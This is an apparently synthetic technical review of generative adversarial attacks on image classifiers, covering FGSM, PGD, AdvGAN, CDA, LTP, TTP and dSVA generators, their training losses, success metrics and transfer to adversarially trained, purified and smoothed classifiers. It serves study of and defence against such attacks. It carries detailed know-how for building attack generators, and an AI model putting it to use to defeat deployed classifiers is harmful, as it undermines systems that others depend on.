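# Transferability and retraining cost of generative adversarial attacks against defended classifiers

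## Background: adversarial generators and defended classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most of the work on generative attacks concerns image classifiers built from neural networks. Such a network takes in pixel values, computes a score for every class, and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, but so slightly that a person would still see the same thing in it. A generative adversarial attack makes these examples with a second neural network, the generator, which turns any input into one that the classifier mislabels. The attacker trains the generator against one particular classifier. If the classifier's owner later replaces it or adds a defence, the generator's weights stay the same, and the attack may no longer work.

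The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, and the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it. A classifier labels a photograph "panda", then labels it "gibbon" after a change of about one brightness level per pixel, which is too small to see.

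A toy calculation shows why a tiny change to each pixel can be enough to change a classifier's answer. Imagining a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, a very simple classifier could multiply each of the 10,000 values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, add up the products, and answer "cat" if the sum is above zero and "dog" if it is below. If the picture scores 60, lowering every pixel with a positive weight by one level and raising every pixel with a negative weight by one level takes 0.01 off the sum for each pixel, or 100 in total. The score falls to −40, so the answer becomes "dog". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 1. Goodfellow and colleagues note that, in general, changing each of n inputs by ε in this way moves the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The effect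 grows with the number of pixels, even if the change to each pixel stays the same. They hypothesized that real networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

The ε in that product is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value, so a budget of 8 allows a change of up to 8 levels out of 255. Budgets differ between datasets, which matters when comparing results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, 8 is common. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, many papers allow 16. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the usual budget is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 levels, which is tolerable only because the digits are almost pure black and white. Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the classifier must output one label chosen in advance.

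### Per-image attacks and generators

The older kind of attack works on one image at a time. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss L, meaning how quickly the training error rises as each pixel value rises. It then moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label and θ the classifier's weights. FGSM takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack favoured by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the image back inside the budget (the operation Π) whenever a step leaves it:

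xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The extra steps make the attack stronger. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the classifier for every image.

A generator moves that work to an earlier stage. The attacker trains a network G on many images, using gradients that flow back through the classifier while the classifier's weights stay frozen. After training, attacking a new image takes one forward pass to compute x′ = x + G(x), kept within the budget and the valid pixel range, and needs neither gradients nor the classifier. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, noted that this is faster than even FGSM as long as the generator is not much larger than the classifier. Xiao,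 Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, reported that their generator, AdvGAN, produced 1,000 examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for a slow optimisation attack. These timings exclude the training of the generator. Recent papers, among them *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026), call such attacks "amortized", an accounting term for a cost paid once and spread over later use. The saving shrinks if the attacker has to retrain the generator for every new defence.

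### Levels of access

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the classifier, including its architecture, weights and gradients. FGSM and PGD in their basic form need this access for every image. Xiao and colleagues coined the term "semi-whitebox" for generators, which need it only during training. The term can mislead, because training the generator requires the same access as a white-box attack.

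An attacker with query-only access can send inputs to the classifier and see its outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark, separates score-based attacks, which use the classifier's numerical outputs, from decision-based attacks, which use only the label. An attacker with no access builds the attack on another classifier and hopes that it transfers to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict version of this condition, in which the attacker has no access to the target's parameters or gradients and never queries it while making the examples. Many papers use "black-box" for both query-only access and no access, so the term alone does not show which one a result concerns.

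The target classifier, often called the "victim" in the literature, is the one the attacker wants to fool. A surrogate is an available classifier that the attacker uses in place of the target while building the attack. A substitute is a surrogate that the attacker has trained to imitate the target, using the target's outputs on queries as labels. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a classifier that was not used to build it.

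Attacks on the same hardened CIFAR-10 network were weaker when they were computed without access to it. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Seven-step PGD computed on the network itself cut this to 50.0%. Accuracy fell only to 64.2% when the attack was computed on a separately trained copy with the same defence, and to 86.0% when it was computed on an undefended copy, from which almost none of the effect transferred. Similarity between surrogate and target clearly matters a great deal. *GENADA* (2026), which trains generators against time-series classifiers, recommends a surrogate with the same training data and, ideally, a similar architecture.

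A generator's attack can move from one of these levels to another over time. Suppose an attacker trains a generator with full access to a classifier, and the owner then replaces that classifier with a defended version. The old classifier is now a surrogate and the attack is a transfer attack, although the generator hasn't changed. Xiao and colleagues tested this situation in their main defence experiments, which they list under "semi-whitebox". They trained generators on the original classifiers, unaware of any defence, and tried the resulting attacks on defended ones.

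### Defences

A defended classifier is one that its builders have trained or wrapped so that adversarial examples fool it less often. The oldest defence still in wide use is adversarial training, which makes adversarial examples during the classifier's own training and teaches it the right labels for them. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a nested problem, in which the inner part is an attack and the outer part is ordinary training:

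min over θ of E[ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

They used PGD for the inner part. Their training lowered the same architecture's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 87.3%, from 95.2% with normal training.

Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed classifiers to the training data. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues introduced it in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) after finding that a network trained only on its own one-step examples can learn to make those examples weak instead of resisting strong ones. On an ImageNet classifier, the worst error rate over a set of transferred attacks fell from 40.8% with one-step adversarial training to 33.4% with their method. The defence is designed for transferred attacks and does not hold against white-box iterative attacks.

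Other defences, called purification, leave the classifier unchanged and clean the input first. Some use a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. One such defence won the final round of a 2017 competition with an average accuracy of 95.3%, but Tramèr and colleagues report that its accuracy fell to 11.8% on some of the submitted attacks.

Diffusion purification cleans the input with a diffusion model, a generative network that produces images by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced a version called DiffPure, which adds random noise to the input to mask the perturbation and then uses the model to remove the noise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too much noise destroys the content of the picture, while too little leaves the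 perturbation in place. Purification is also slow, with a running time proportional to the number of diffusion steps.

Randomised smoothing is the odd one out because it comes with a proof. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to the input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label cannot change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

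R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label under noise, p_B an upper bound on that of any other label, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R comes to about 0.64. "Shorter" here refers to ordinary Euclidean length (the ℓ₂ norm), with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of images at radius 0.5.

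Inside the certified radius, the guarantee applies whether the perturbation comes from PGD, an old generator or a retrained one. It holds with high probability, because the probabilities behind it are estimated by sampling. But the radius is small compared with the perturbation budgets used in this field. A change of 16 levels in every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 24, while the largest radius in their ImageNet results is 3.0. Randomised smoothing may still help against a generator with that budget, but the proof no longer applies.

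### How papers count success

A figure such as "70% success" means little without the paper's definition of success. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) uses the fooling rate, which it calls the "fooling ratio". This is the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. Wang and colleagues use an attack success rate equal to the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels, including any it mislabeled before the attack. A stricter version of the attack success rate is calculated only over images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. The increase in error is the error rate under attack minus the error rate without it.

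Suppose a defended classifier mislabels 40 of 100 images before any attack. This error rate is plausible, since the smoothed ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.5 mislabels 43% of unaltered images. An attack then turns 30 of the 60 correct labels into wrong ones. Of the 40 images that were already mislabeled, 10 switch to another wrong label and 30 keep the same wrong label.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
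|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | (30 + 10) / 100 | 40% |
| Attack success rate, all images | (30 + 40) / 100 | 70% |
| Attack success rate, only images correct before | 30 / 60 | 50% |
| Increase in error | 70% − 40% | 30 points |

If a classifier already misclassifies 40% of clean images, an attack that leaves every image unchanged will have an error rate of 40% but a fooling rate of zero, because the fooling rate counts only changed predictions. The two measures differ little for an accurate classifier. At a budget of 10, Poursaeed and colleagues report that a generator attacking the ImageNet classifier VGG-16 has a fooling rate of 80.8% and an error rate of 82.3% (17.7% remaining accuracy). For defended classifiers, the choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a basic iterative attack succeeds 5.9% of the time against a denoiser and 39.7% against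 an adversarially trained classifier, but several much stronger attacks barely exceed 40% against the latter. Most of that 40% was probably misclassified before the attack. Reporting error rates both with and without the attack avoids this problem. Tramèr and colleagues report that the attack raises the error rate from 22.0% to 51.2% for an undefended network and from 24.2% to 33.4% for one with ensemble adversarial training, increases of about 29 and 9 points.

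### Origins in 2017 and 2018

Several generators of this kind appeared within about a year. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, February 2017) presented MalGAN, which alters the feature list of a malicious program and trains its generator using a substitute model fitted to a malware detector's outputs. A month later, Baluja and Fischer introduced adversarial transformation networks, which are targeted generators for images, and gave early evidence that such attacks can transfer poorly. One set of generators, trained against a single MNIST classifier, succeeded on 82.5% of images with that classifier but on only 7.7% to 28.9% with four others. The rate was 15.7% with a classifier that differed from the original only in its starting weights. In December 2017, Poursaeed and colleagues added a hard limit on the perturbation and also covered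 universal perturbations, which are single patterns that work on most images. Their patterns transferred well between similar architectures (89.6% fooling rate from VGG-16 to VGG-19) and much less well between different ones (31.9% from ResNet-152 to VGG-16). AdvGAN, published in 2018, added another network during training to keep the altered images realistic.

### The transfer gap and the amortisation gap

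Two differences in attack success help show what a generator loses when its target becomes a defended classifier. The transfer gap is the success of a generator retrained on the defended classifier minus that of one carried over unchanged, so it measures how much retraining helps. The amortisation gap is the success of the best per-image attack minus that of a generator trained on the same classifier. It measures how much success the attacker loses by using one network for all images instead of running a new search for each.

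Suppose that, of the same 100 images, a carried-over generator leaves 48 with wrong labels, a retrained generator 70 and a long PGD attack 82. The transfer gap is then 22 points and the amortisation gap 12. Measuring the increase in error gives the same gaps, because the 40 prior errors are subtracted from every total and cancel out. Measuring success only among the 60 images that were correct before gives larger gaps, about 37 and 20 points, if all 40 earlier errors remain errors. The attacks need to be compared on the same images, with the same budget and measure, and few papers report all the numbers needed to do this.

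In practice, the "best" per-image attack is the strongest one anyone has run. On a public, adversarially trained MNIST classifier from Mądry's group, Xiao and colleagues report 88.93% accuracy under AdvGAN and 91.69% under the strongest per-image attack in their comparison, an amortisation gap of about minus 3 points. Mądry and colleagues had reduced their own MNIST network's accuracy to 89.3% with 100 steps of PGD and 20 random restarts. The two papers may not have used identical weights, but the longer search removes most of the difference. A generator cannot beat the best possible per-image attack, because a per-image search could choose the same image the generator produces, so a negative amortisation gap means the search stopped too early.

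## How a generator is trained against one classifier

Both gaps result from how a generator is trained. Training uses the classifier's gradient to update the generator's weights rather than a single image, and the attacker keeps only those weights afterwards.

The basic procedure has changed little since 2019, and most research since then has focused on the choice of loss. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the procedure as a short algorithm, and *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) follows nearly the same steps.

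### One training update

The attacker starts with a classifier whose weights are known, a collection of images, and a generator with random weights. The generator is usually a type of network first built to change the style of pictures. It shrinks the image, processes it in several blocks, and enlarges it back to its original size. Each training update has six steps.

1. The attacker draws a small batch of images, often 16.
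2. The generator turns each image x into an output G(x). In most recent designs this is a complete image, which may differ from x by any amount. In AdvGAN it is a perturbation that the attacker adds to x.
3. Clipping pulls the output back inside the perturbation budget: x′ = min( x + ε, max( G(x), x − ε ) ). With a budget of 10, a pixel of brightness 120 and an output of 200 becomes 130, while an output of 125 stays at 125. A second clip keeps all values between 0 and 255.
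4. The classifier processes x′. Its own weights are frozen.
5. A loss function turns the classifier's response into a single number that measures how well the attack is working.
6. Backpropagation computes how that number would change with each of the generator's weights, and an optimiser shifts the weights in the direction that helps the attack.

Writing w for the generator's weights, the gradient in the last step is a product of three factors:

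∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂x′) · (∂x′/∂G(x)) · (∂G(x)/∂w)

The first factor measures how the loss would change if each pixel of the altered image became slightly brighter. It is the only factor that depends on the classifier, and PGD follows the same gradient when it attacks a single image. The second factor comes from the clipping. It is 1 for a pixel whose output lies within the budget and 0 for a pixel outside it, because outputs of 200 and 201 are both clipped to 130. A pixel outside the budget contributes nothing to the current update, but its output may still change because all pixels share the same weights. The third factor depends only on the generator.

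If the attacker uses plain gradient steps, the generator's final weights equal its random starting weights plus the sum of all the updates. Adam, the optimiser in most of these papers, also rescales each update. Every update contains a gradient from the same frozen classifier, so a different classifier would have led to different final weights. Nothing in the training loop tests whether the attack works on any other classifier, so transfer depends on how much the two classifiers have in common. This fits Baluja and Fischer's finding that most of the attack's success disappeared even when the classifiers differed only in their starting weights.

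### AdvGAN's three-part objective

Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN to minimise a sum of three terms:

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

The weights α and β balance the loss terms. L_adv is the attack loss and the only term that involves the classifier. In the targeted version, it is low when the classifier assigns the altered image to the chosen class t. The experiments used a margin loss, which is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, with a floor of zero. If t scores 4 and the best other class scores 6, the loss is 2. Once t has the highest score, the loss is zero and this term contributes no gradient.

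L_GAN comes from a discriminator D, an additional network that learns to tell altered images from unaltered ones:

L_GAN = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log( 1 − D(x + G(x)) ) ]

D outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is high for images that look unaltered. Its training raises L_GAN and the generator's training lowers it, so the two networks work against each other, as in any generative adversarial network. (The experiments used a least-squares variant of this formula because it trains more stably.)

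The last term limits the size of the perturbation:

L_hinge = E[ max( 0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c ) ]

It is zero as long as the perturbation's Euclidean length stays below a chosen bound c, and grows with any excess.

Xiao and colleagues tested this objective on MNIST with parts removed, keeping the budget at 0.3. The attack succeeded on 98.3% of images with all three terms and on 91.1% without the discriminator. When they also replaced the hinge with a plain penalty on length, similar to Baluja and Fischer's objective, success fell to 86.2%. A plain penalty discourages even perturbations well within the bound, which may account for the last drop. The discriminator's effect is harder to explain, since one would expect an extra constraint to weaken the attack. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN's high success may come from its examples being closer to real images. However, their ablation covers only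 handwritten digits, and the later ImageNet generators described below rely on clipping without a realism discriminator.

The three-part design is still in use. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) applies it to systems that identify people from recordings of their brain activity. Its loss combines an attack term, a discriminator term and a penalty on size, plus a fourth term that its type of generator requires. Training the generator requires gradients, which the attacker in this study cannot get from the real system. The study therefore first trains a small surrogate network to predict the system's similarity scores, then freezes it and uses its gradients to train the generator.

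### The relativistic loss

Without a discriminator, the simplest untargeted objective is to maximise the classifier's ordinary training loss, cross-entropy, on the altered images. Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators this way. Naseer and colleagues proposed a different loss in 2019, and later papers call the resulting attack CDA (cross-domain attack).

Both losses start from the classifier's logits, the raw class scores before their conversion into probabilities. Let a be the logits for the clean image, a′ those for the altered image, and y the true class. The conversion is the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Ordinary cross-entropy applies it to a′, and the relativistic version applies it to the change in the logits:

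CE = −log softmax(a′)_y

RCE = −log softmax(a′ − a)_y

In both cases, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit is that class's softmax value minus 1. The size of this gradient measures how strongly the loss pushes the logit down.

In an example with three classes, where the first is correct, the clean image has logits (8, 2, 1) and the altered image has (5, 4, 1). The attack has reduced the gap between the first two classes from 6 to 1, but the classifier still picks the correct class.

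| | Ordinary cross-entropy | Relativistic cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that enter the softmax | (5, 4, 1) | (−3, 2, 0) |
| Softmax value of the true class | 0.72 | 0.006 |
| Size of the true-class gradient | 0.28 | 0.99 |

The difference is larger at the start, because ordinary cross-entropy gives the smallest gradients on the images that are furthest from being misclassified. If the altered image still has the clean logits (8, 2, 1), the classifier is almost certain of its answer, and the gradient is only 0.003. The relativistic loss gives a gradient of 0.67, because all three logit changes are zero and each class receives a softmax value of one third.

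Naseer and colleagues (2019) attribute the more efficient training and stronger attacks to the stronger gradients. That explanation is probably incomplete, because they train with Adam, which largely cancels out any uniform change in gradient size. Adam does not cancel changes in the relative weight of images, and the relativistic loss gives more weight to images that do not yet fool the classifier. The relativistic gradient is also sometimes smaller. If the classifier already misclassifies an image, and its logits are (2, 8, 1) both before and after the perturbation, the relativistic gradient is 0.67, compared with 0.998 for ordinary cross-entropy.

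For its direct comparison, the paper trains generators on a dataset of paintings against ResNet-152 and tests them on other ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 10. It reports fooling rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Target classifier | Ordinary | Relativistic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.2% | 87.0% | 7.7 points |
| VGG-19 | 79.0% | 85.9% | 6.9 points |
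| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 69.3% | 77.8% | 8.5 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.5% | 75.2% | 8.8 points |

The gain from the relativistic loss depends a good deal on the surrogate. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) repeats the comparison with several surrogates, again using paintings. With ResNet-152, the average fooling rate on four other classifiers rose from 68.0% under ordinary cross-entropy to 78.9% under the relativistic loss, which agrees with the original result. With DenseNet-121 there was no gain (73.2% under cross-entropy and 73.0% under the relativistic loss). With a chest X-ray diagnosis network as the surrogate, the relativistic loss did worse, at 57.5% compared with 68.0%.

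### Losses on internal features

Cross-entropy, in either form, depends on the classifier's final layer and therefore on where that particular classifier draws the boundaries between classes. Nakka and Salzmann suspected that generators trained this way overfit to those boundaries. Their attack, usually called LTP after the paper's title, measures its loss inside the network instead:

L_feat = ‖ f_l(x) − f_l(x′) ‖²

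Here f_l(x) is the set of activations that the image x produces at layer l. Training maximises the distance between the activations of the clean and altered images, and this change then carries through to the output. The formula contains no label, so a feature loss works with any network that turns images into useful features. CDA can also be trained without human labels, by using the classifier's own predictions on the clean images, but it still needs a network that outputs classes.

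How well an attack transfers depends partly on which layer it disturbs. Layers near the input respond to colours and edges, and Nakka and Salzmann found that disturbing them takes larger perturbations. Layers near the output are specialised for the network's own task, so attacks on them work well on the surrogate but transfer poorly. The layers in between respond to textures and are similar across architectures. Nakka and Salzmann tried about five positions in each network and kept the best. In tests with generators trained on ImageNet, the average fooling rate on classifiers other than the surrogate was 86.8% for LTP, 76.5% for CDA and 73.5% for ordinary cross-entropy.

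The perturbations consist of repeating patterns, and Nakka and Salzmann showed that these match the patterns that the surrogate's most disturbed filters respond to. The most disturbed filters in VGG-16 and SqueezeNet look similar, which would explain why an attack on one also works on the other. By the same reasoning, a classifier without such filters should be harder to fool.

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined how narrow this dependence is. An LTP generator trained on VGG-16 put nearly the same circular texture on every image. Of the 512 channels in the attacked layer, one changed strongly, a few changed moderately, and about 424 (83%) hardly changed. The loss covers the whole layer, but the easiest way to increase it was evidently through one group of related channels. They therefore trained separate generators, each against a single channel, and used another classifier, DenseNet-121,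 to pick the most promising ones. The best generator had an average fooling rate of 84.0% on 16 convolutional classifiers, compared with 71.5% for LTP. On seven vision transformers, which have a different architecture, its average was only 25.0%, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier attack.

Many later attacks replace the squared distance with cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two sets of features and ignores their length. Cosine similarity is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular, and training minimizes it. Jeong and colleagues keep this loss and add a term that compares the generator's internal features with those of a slowly updated copy of itself. The surrogate still affects training only through the cosine loss.

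### dSVA and self-supervised surrogates

A feature loss needs no classes, so the surrogate need not be a classifier. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator called dSVA against two vision transformers that had learned from unlabeled images. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and exchange information between them. One, DINO, learned by comparing different views of the same image, and its features mostly capture overall shape. The other, MAE, learned by filling in hidden patches, and its features capture more of the local texture.

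Inside a transformer layer, each patch has a query, a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys to decide how much each patch should draw on the others, and then mixes the values accordingly. Earlier feature attacks used the output of a whole layer. Wu and colleagues found that this transferred less well than attacking the parts, and they settled on DINO's keys and MAE's queries. The loss is

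L = λ · cos( S₁ ⊙ F₁(x), S₁ ⊙ F₁(x′) ) + (1 − λ) · cos( S₂ ⊙ F₂(x), S₂ ⊙ F₂(x′) )

with F₁ for DINO's features and F₂ for MAE's. S₁ and S₂ are maps of how much attention each network pays to each patch, and the symbol ⊙ means that they multiply the features patch by patch, so that the main object counts for more than the background. With λ at 0.5, both networks have equal weight, and the generator receives the sum of two gradients from networks that learned in different ways.

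Using DINO and MAE together gave a higher fooling rate than using either alone. On the classifier Inception-v3, the rate was 78.5% with DINO, 77.8% with MAE and 89.7% with both. On Swin-B, a transformer, the rates were 33.1%, 47.4% and 59.8%. Transfer also improved with layer depth up to the second-to-last layer and fell at the last one, which fits Nakka and Salzmann's view that final layers are too specialised.

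It is less clear whether dSVA is better than the older attacks. Wu and colleagues compared it with CDA and a cosine-based attack, and it did better on most classifiers that were unlike those attacks' surrogates. They did not test LTP, but Wang and colleagues included it in a benchmark with a larger budget of 16. Their results over seven undefended classifiers (leaving out ResNet-50, the benchmark's default surrogate) average 87.5% for LTP, 76.7% for CDA, 68.9% for dSVA and 50.7% for GE-AdvGAN, a later variant of AdvGAN. dSVA had the highest rate of the four only on the transformer ViT. The two papers use different classifiers, budgets and surrogates, so neither ranking is final, but the benchmark gives no reason to think that LTP's 2021 loss is obsolete.

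### Targeted training by matching distributions

Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. The obvious way to train a targeted generator is to minimise cross-entropy with the target label in place of the true one. The targeted loss in the 2019 paper on CDA adds a second term, the classifier's cross-entropy on the clean image. But neither the clean image nor the frozen classifier changes with the generator's weights, so this term has zero gradient and no effect on training.

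Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, replaced the target label with examples. Their attack, TTP, uses a set of real images of the target class, say fire engines, and trains the generator until altered pictures of anything else produce similar features. For each update, the attacker draws a batch of source images and a batch of target images and passes both through the frozen surrogate. A softmax turns each set of features into a distribution, and the loss compares the distributions P′ of the altered images with the distributions Q of the target images:

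L = KL(P′ ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P′)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Its value depends on their order, so the loss adds the divergences in both directions. For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the sum is about 2.3. In practice, the loss pairs each altered image with a randomly drawn target image. The pairs change from batch to batch, so the generator cannot just copy one fire engine and has to produce features that suit the class in general.

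TTP's loss has two further terms. The first repeats the comparison using source images that the attacker has rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured before they enter the generator, which favours target patterns that survive such changes. The second measures how similar the altered images in a batch are to the altered versions of their transformed copies, does the same among the target images, and penalises differences between the two sets. TTP also smooths the generator's output slightly before clipping.

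With VGG-19 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, TTP moved 32.6% of images into the chosen class on a Wide ResNet, compared with 8.4% for CDA, 7.8% for ordinary cross-entropy, and 2.0% for the best per-image attack. The advantage was smaller between more closely related networks. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, TTP succeeded on 81.6% of images and CDA on 73.6%. An ablation on a classifier trained on restyled images indicates that most of the gain comes from the new objective. The first loss term alone had more than twice the success rate of either form of cross-entropy, and adding the transformed copies clearly raised the rate again.

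TTP also works with a surrogate trained without labels. The attacker still needs images of the target class (1,300 per class in the experiments), but the surrogate does not need a category for that class.

### What stays fixed after training

A trained generator is tied to its surrogate classifier because the surrogate's gradients shaped all of the generator's weights. *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"*, the code release for CDA, therefore provides separate generators for ResNet-152, Inception-v3, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Even closely related surrogates produce different generators. In the notes to their code, Naseer and colleagues describe two TTP generators with the target class "snowmobile". The one trained against DenseNet-121 mainly produced the vehicle's blades, while the one trained against DenseNet-169 produced the pine trees in the background.

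Training also fixes the loss and the layer it applies to. In TTP, it fixes the target class too, so the attacker needs a new generator for each surrogate and each class. The attacker cannot adjust these choices later, because they affect the finished generator only through its weights. Changing them means training again, although the attacker may be able to start from the old weights.

The input images can change freely after training. A generator trained on paintings accepts photographs, and the CDA code handles images of any size. In CDA, LTP, TTP and dSVA, the budget can change too, because clipping happens last, outside the generator. If the raw output for a pixel of brightness 120 is 150, the same weights give 130 after clipping with a budget of 10 and 136 with a budget of 16. The result may be weaker than that of a generator trained for the new budget, since the training loss was computed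 only on images clipped to the old one. AdvGAN is less flexible because its hinge term trains the generator to keep perturbations near a set size, so an attacker can clip them further but gains little from a larger budget.

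## How well generators transfer to defended classifiers

To test transfer to a defended classifier, researchers usually train a generator against an undefended surrogate, then run it without retraining on the defended classifier. Published success rates range from below 1% to 97%. Some of that range reflects differences in generator quality, but much of it comes from the choice of defence and perturbation budget, and from whether the measure counts images that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway. These tests provide only one of the two quantities needed to calculate the transfer gap, the success rate of the unchanged generator.

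### Early tests on digits and small pictures

Xiao and colleagues ran this test in 2018 with AdvGAN. They trained three defended versions of each of three MNIST networks (A, B and C) and two CIFAR-10 networks, one with FGSM adversarial training, one with ensemble adversarial training, and one with iterative adversarial training using PGD. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10. Each range in the table covers the three defended versions of one network.

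| Network | FGSM | Slow optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 1.6–4.4% | 3.0–4.6% | 5.6–8.0% |
| MNIST, B | 2.7–9.0% | 3.0–4.5% | 5.8–7.2% |
| MNIST, C | 1.6–2.7% | 1.9–3.0% | 12.6–18.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.0–22.8% | 10.3–21.4% | 14.3–29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 4.7–14.9% | 7.6–13.9% | 13.9–20.8% |

AdvGAN beat the slow optimisation attack in all 15 comparisons and FGSM in 14 of them. The exception was network B with iterative adversarial training, where FGSM succeeded on 9.0% of images and AdvGAN on 6.6%. Even so, the defences stopped most of AdvGAN's attacks, which had succeeded on 99.3% of images against the undefended Wide ResNet.

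On CIFAR-10, every attack scores highest against iterative adversarial training, even though it is the strongest of the three defences. The scores may include errors that the classifier makes without any attack, which would explain this. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 12.7% of unaltered images, and 14.0% when the attack came from an undefended copy. FGSM and the optimisation attack have similar scores on the iteratively trained Wide ResNet, at 14.9% and 13.9%. If these scores do count all errors, AdvGAN's 20.8% is only about 8 points above the error rate without an attack.

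Xiao and colleagues also repeated the test with a substitute in place of the undefended classifier. For network B, the generator trained on the substitute succeeded on 10.3% to 12.2% of images against the defended versions, compared with 5.8% to 7.2% for the generator trained on B itself. The substitute had the same design as network C, which had been the best surrogate in the first test. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the generator trained on the substitute did slightly worse than the one trained on the ResNet itself, succeeding on 12.5% to 24.3% of images.

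FGSM is a weak baseline, though. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) added PGD to the comparison, along with a new generator that takes the target class as an input, so one network can target any class. PGD beat AdvGAN in 7 of 12 cases, including all three on MNIST network A, where PGD scored from 11.1% to 20.6%. The AI-GAN generator beat AdvGAN in most cases, with a top score of 23.9%.

The CIFAR-10 half of that comparison is hard to interpret. Against the iteratively trained ResNet, AdvGAN scores 9.3% in the 2020 paper and 29.5% in the original. The 2020 scores for PGD, AdvGAN and AI-GAN on CIFAR-10 all lie between 8% and 12.5%. All the attacks there are targeted, and with ten classes a random target matches an image's true class one time in ten. Unless the researchers left those images out, an attack with no effect would score about 10%. But this doesn't explain why FGSM scores close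 to zero in some of the same tests.

### Older defences on ImageNet

Transfer looked much better on ImageNet, where researchers used larger budgets and a weaker defence. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, the 2019 paper that introduced CDA, trained its generators against an ordinary Inception-v3. The targets included three classifiers with ensemble adversarial training, two based on Inception-v3 and one on Inception-ResNet-v2. The budget was 16, and the test set was 1,000 ImageNet photographs from a 2017 competition on attacks and defences. The last row of the table gives the best of the compared per-image attacks that used the same surrogate.

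| Generator's training images | Undefended classifiers | Defended Inception-v3, first version | Defended Inception-v3, second version | Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings (about 80,000) | 98.9–99.8% | 69.3% | 74.6% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet (1.2 million) | 97.5–99.1% | 55.4% | 60.5% | 36.4% |
| Comics (about 50,000) | 98.7–99.8% | 39.3% | 46.8% | 23.3% |
| None (per-image attack) | 59.2–75.2% | 46.9% | 47.1% | 37.4% |

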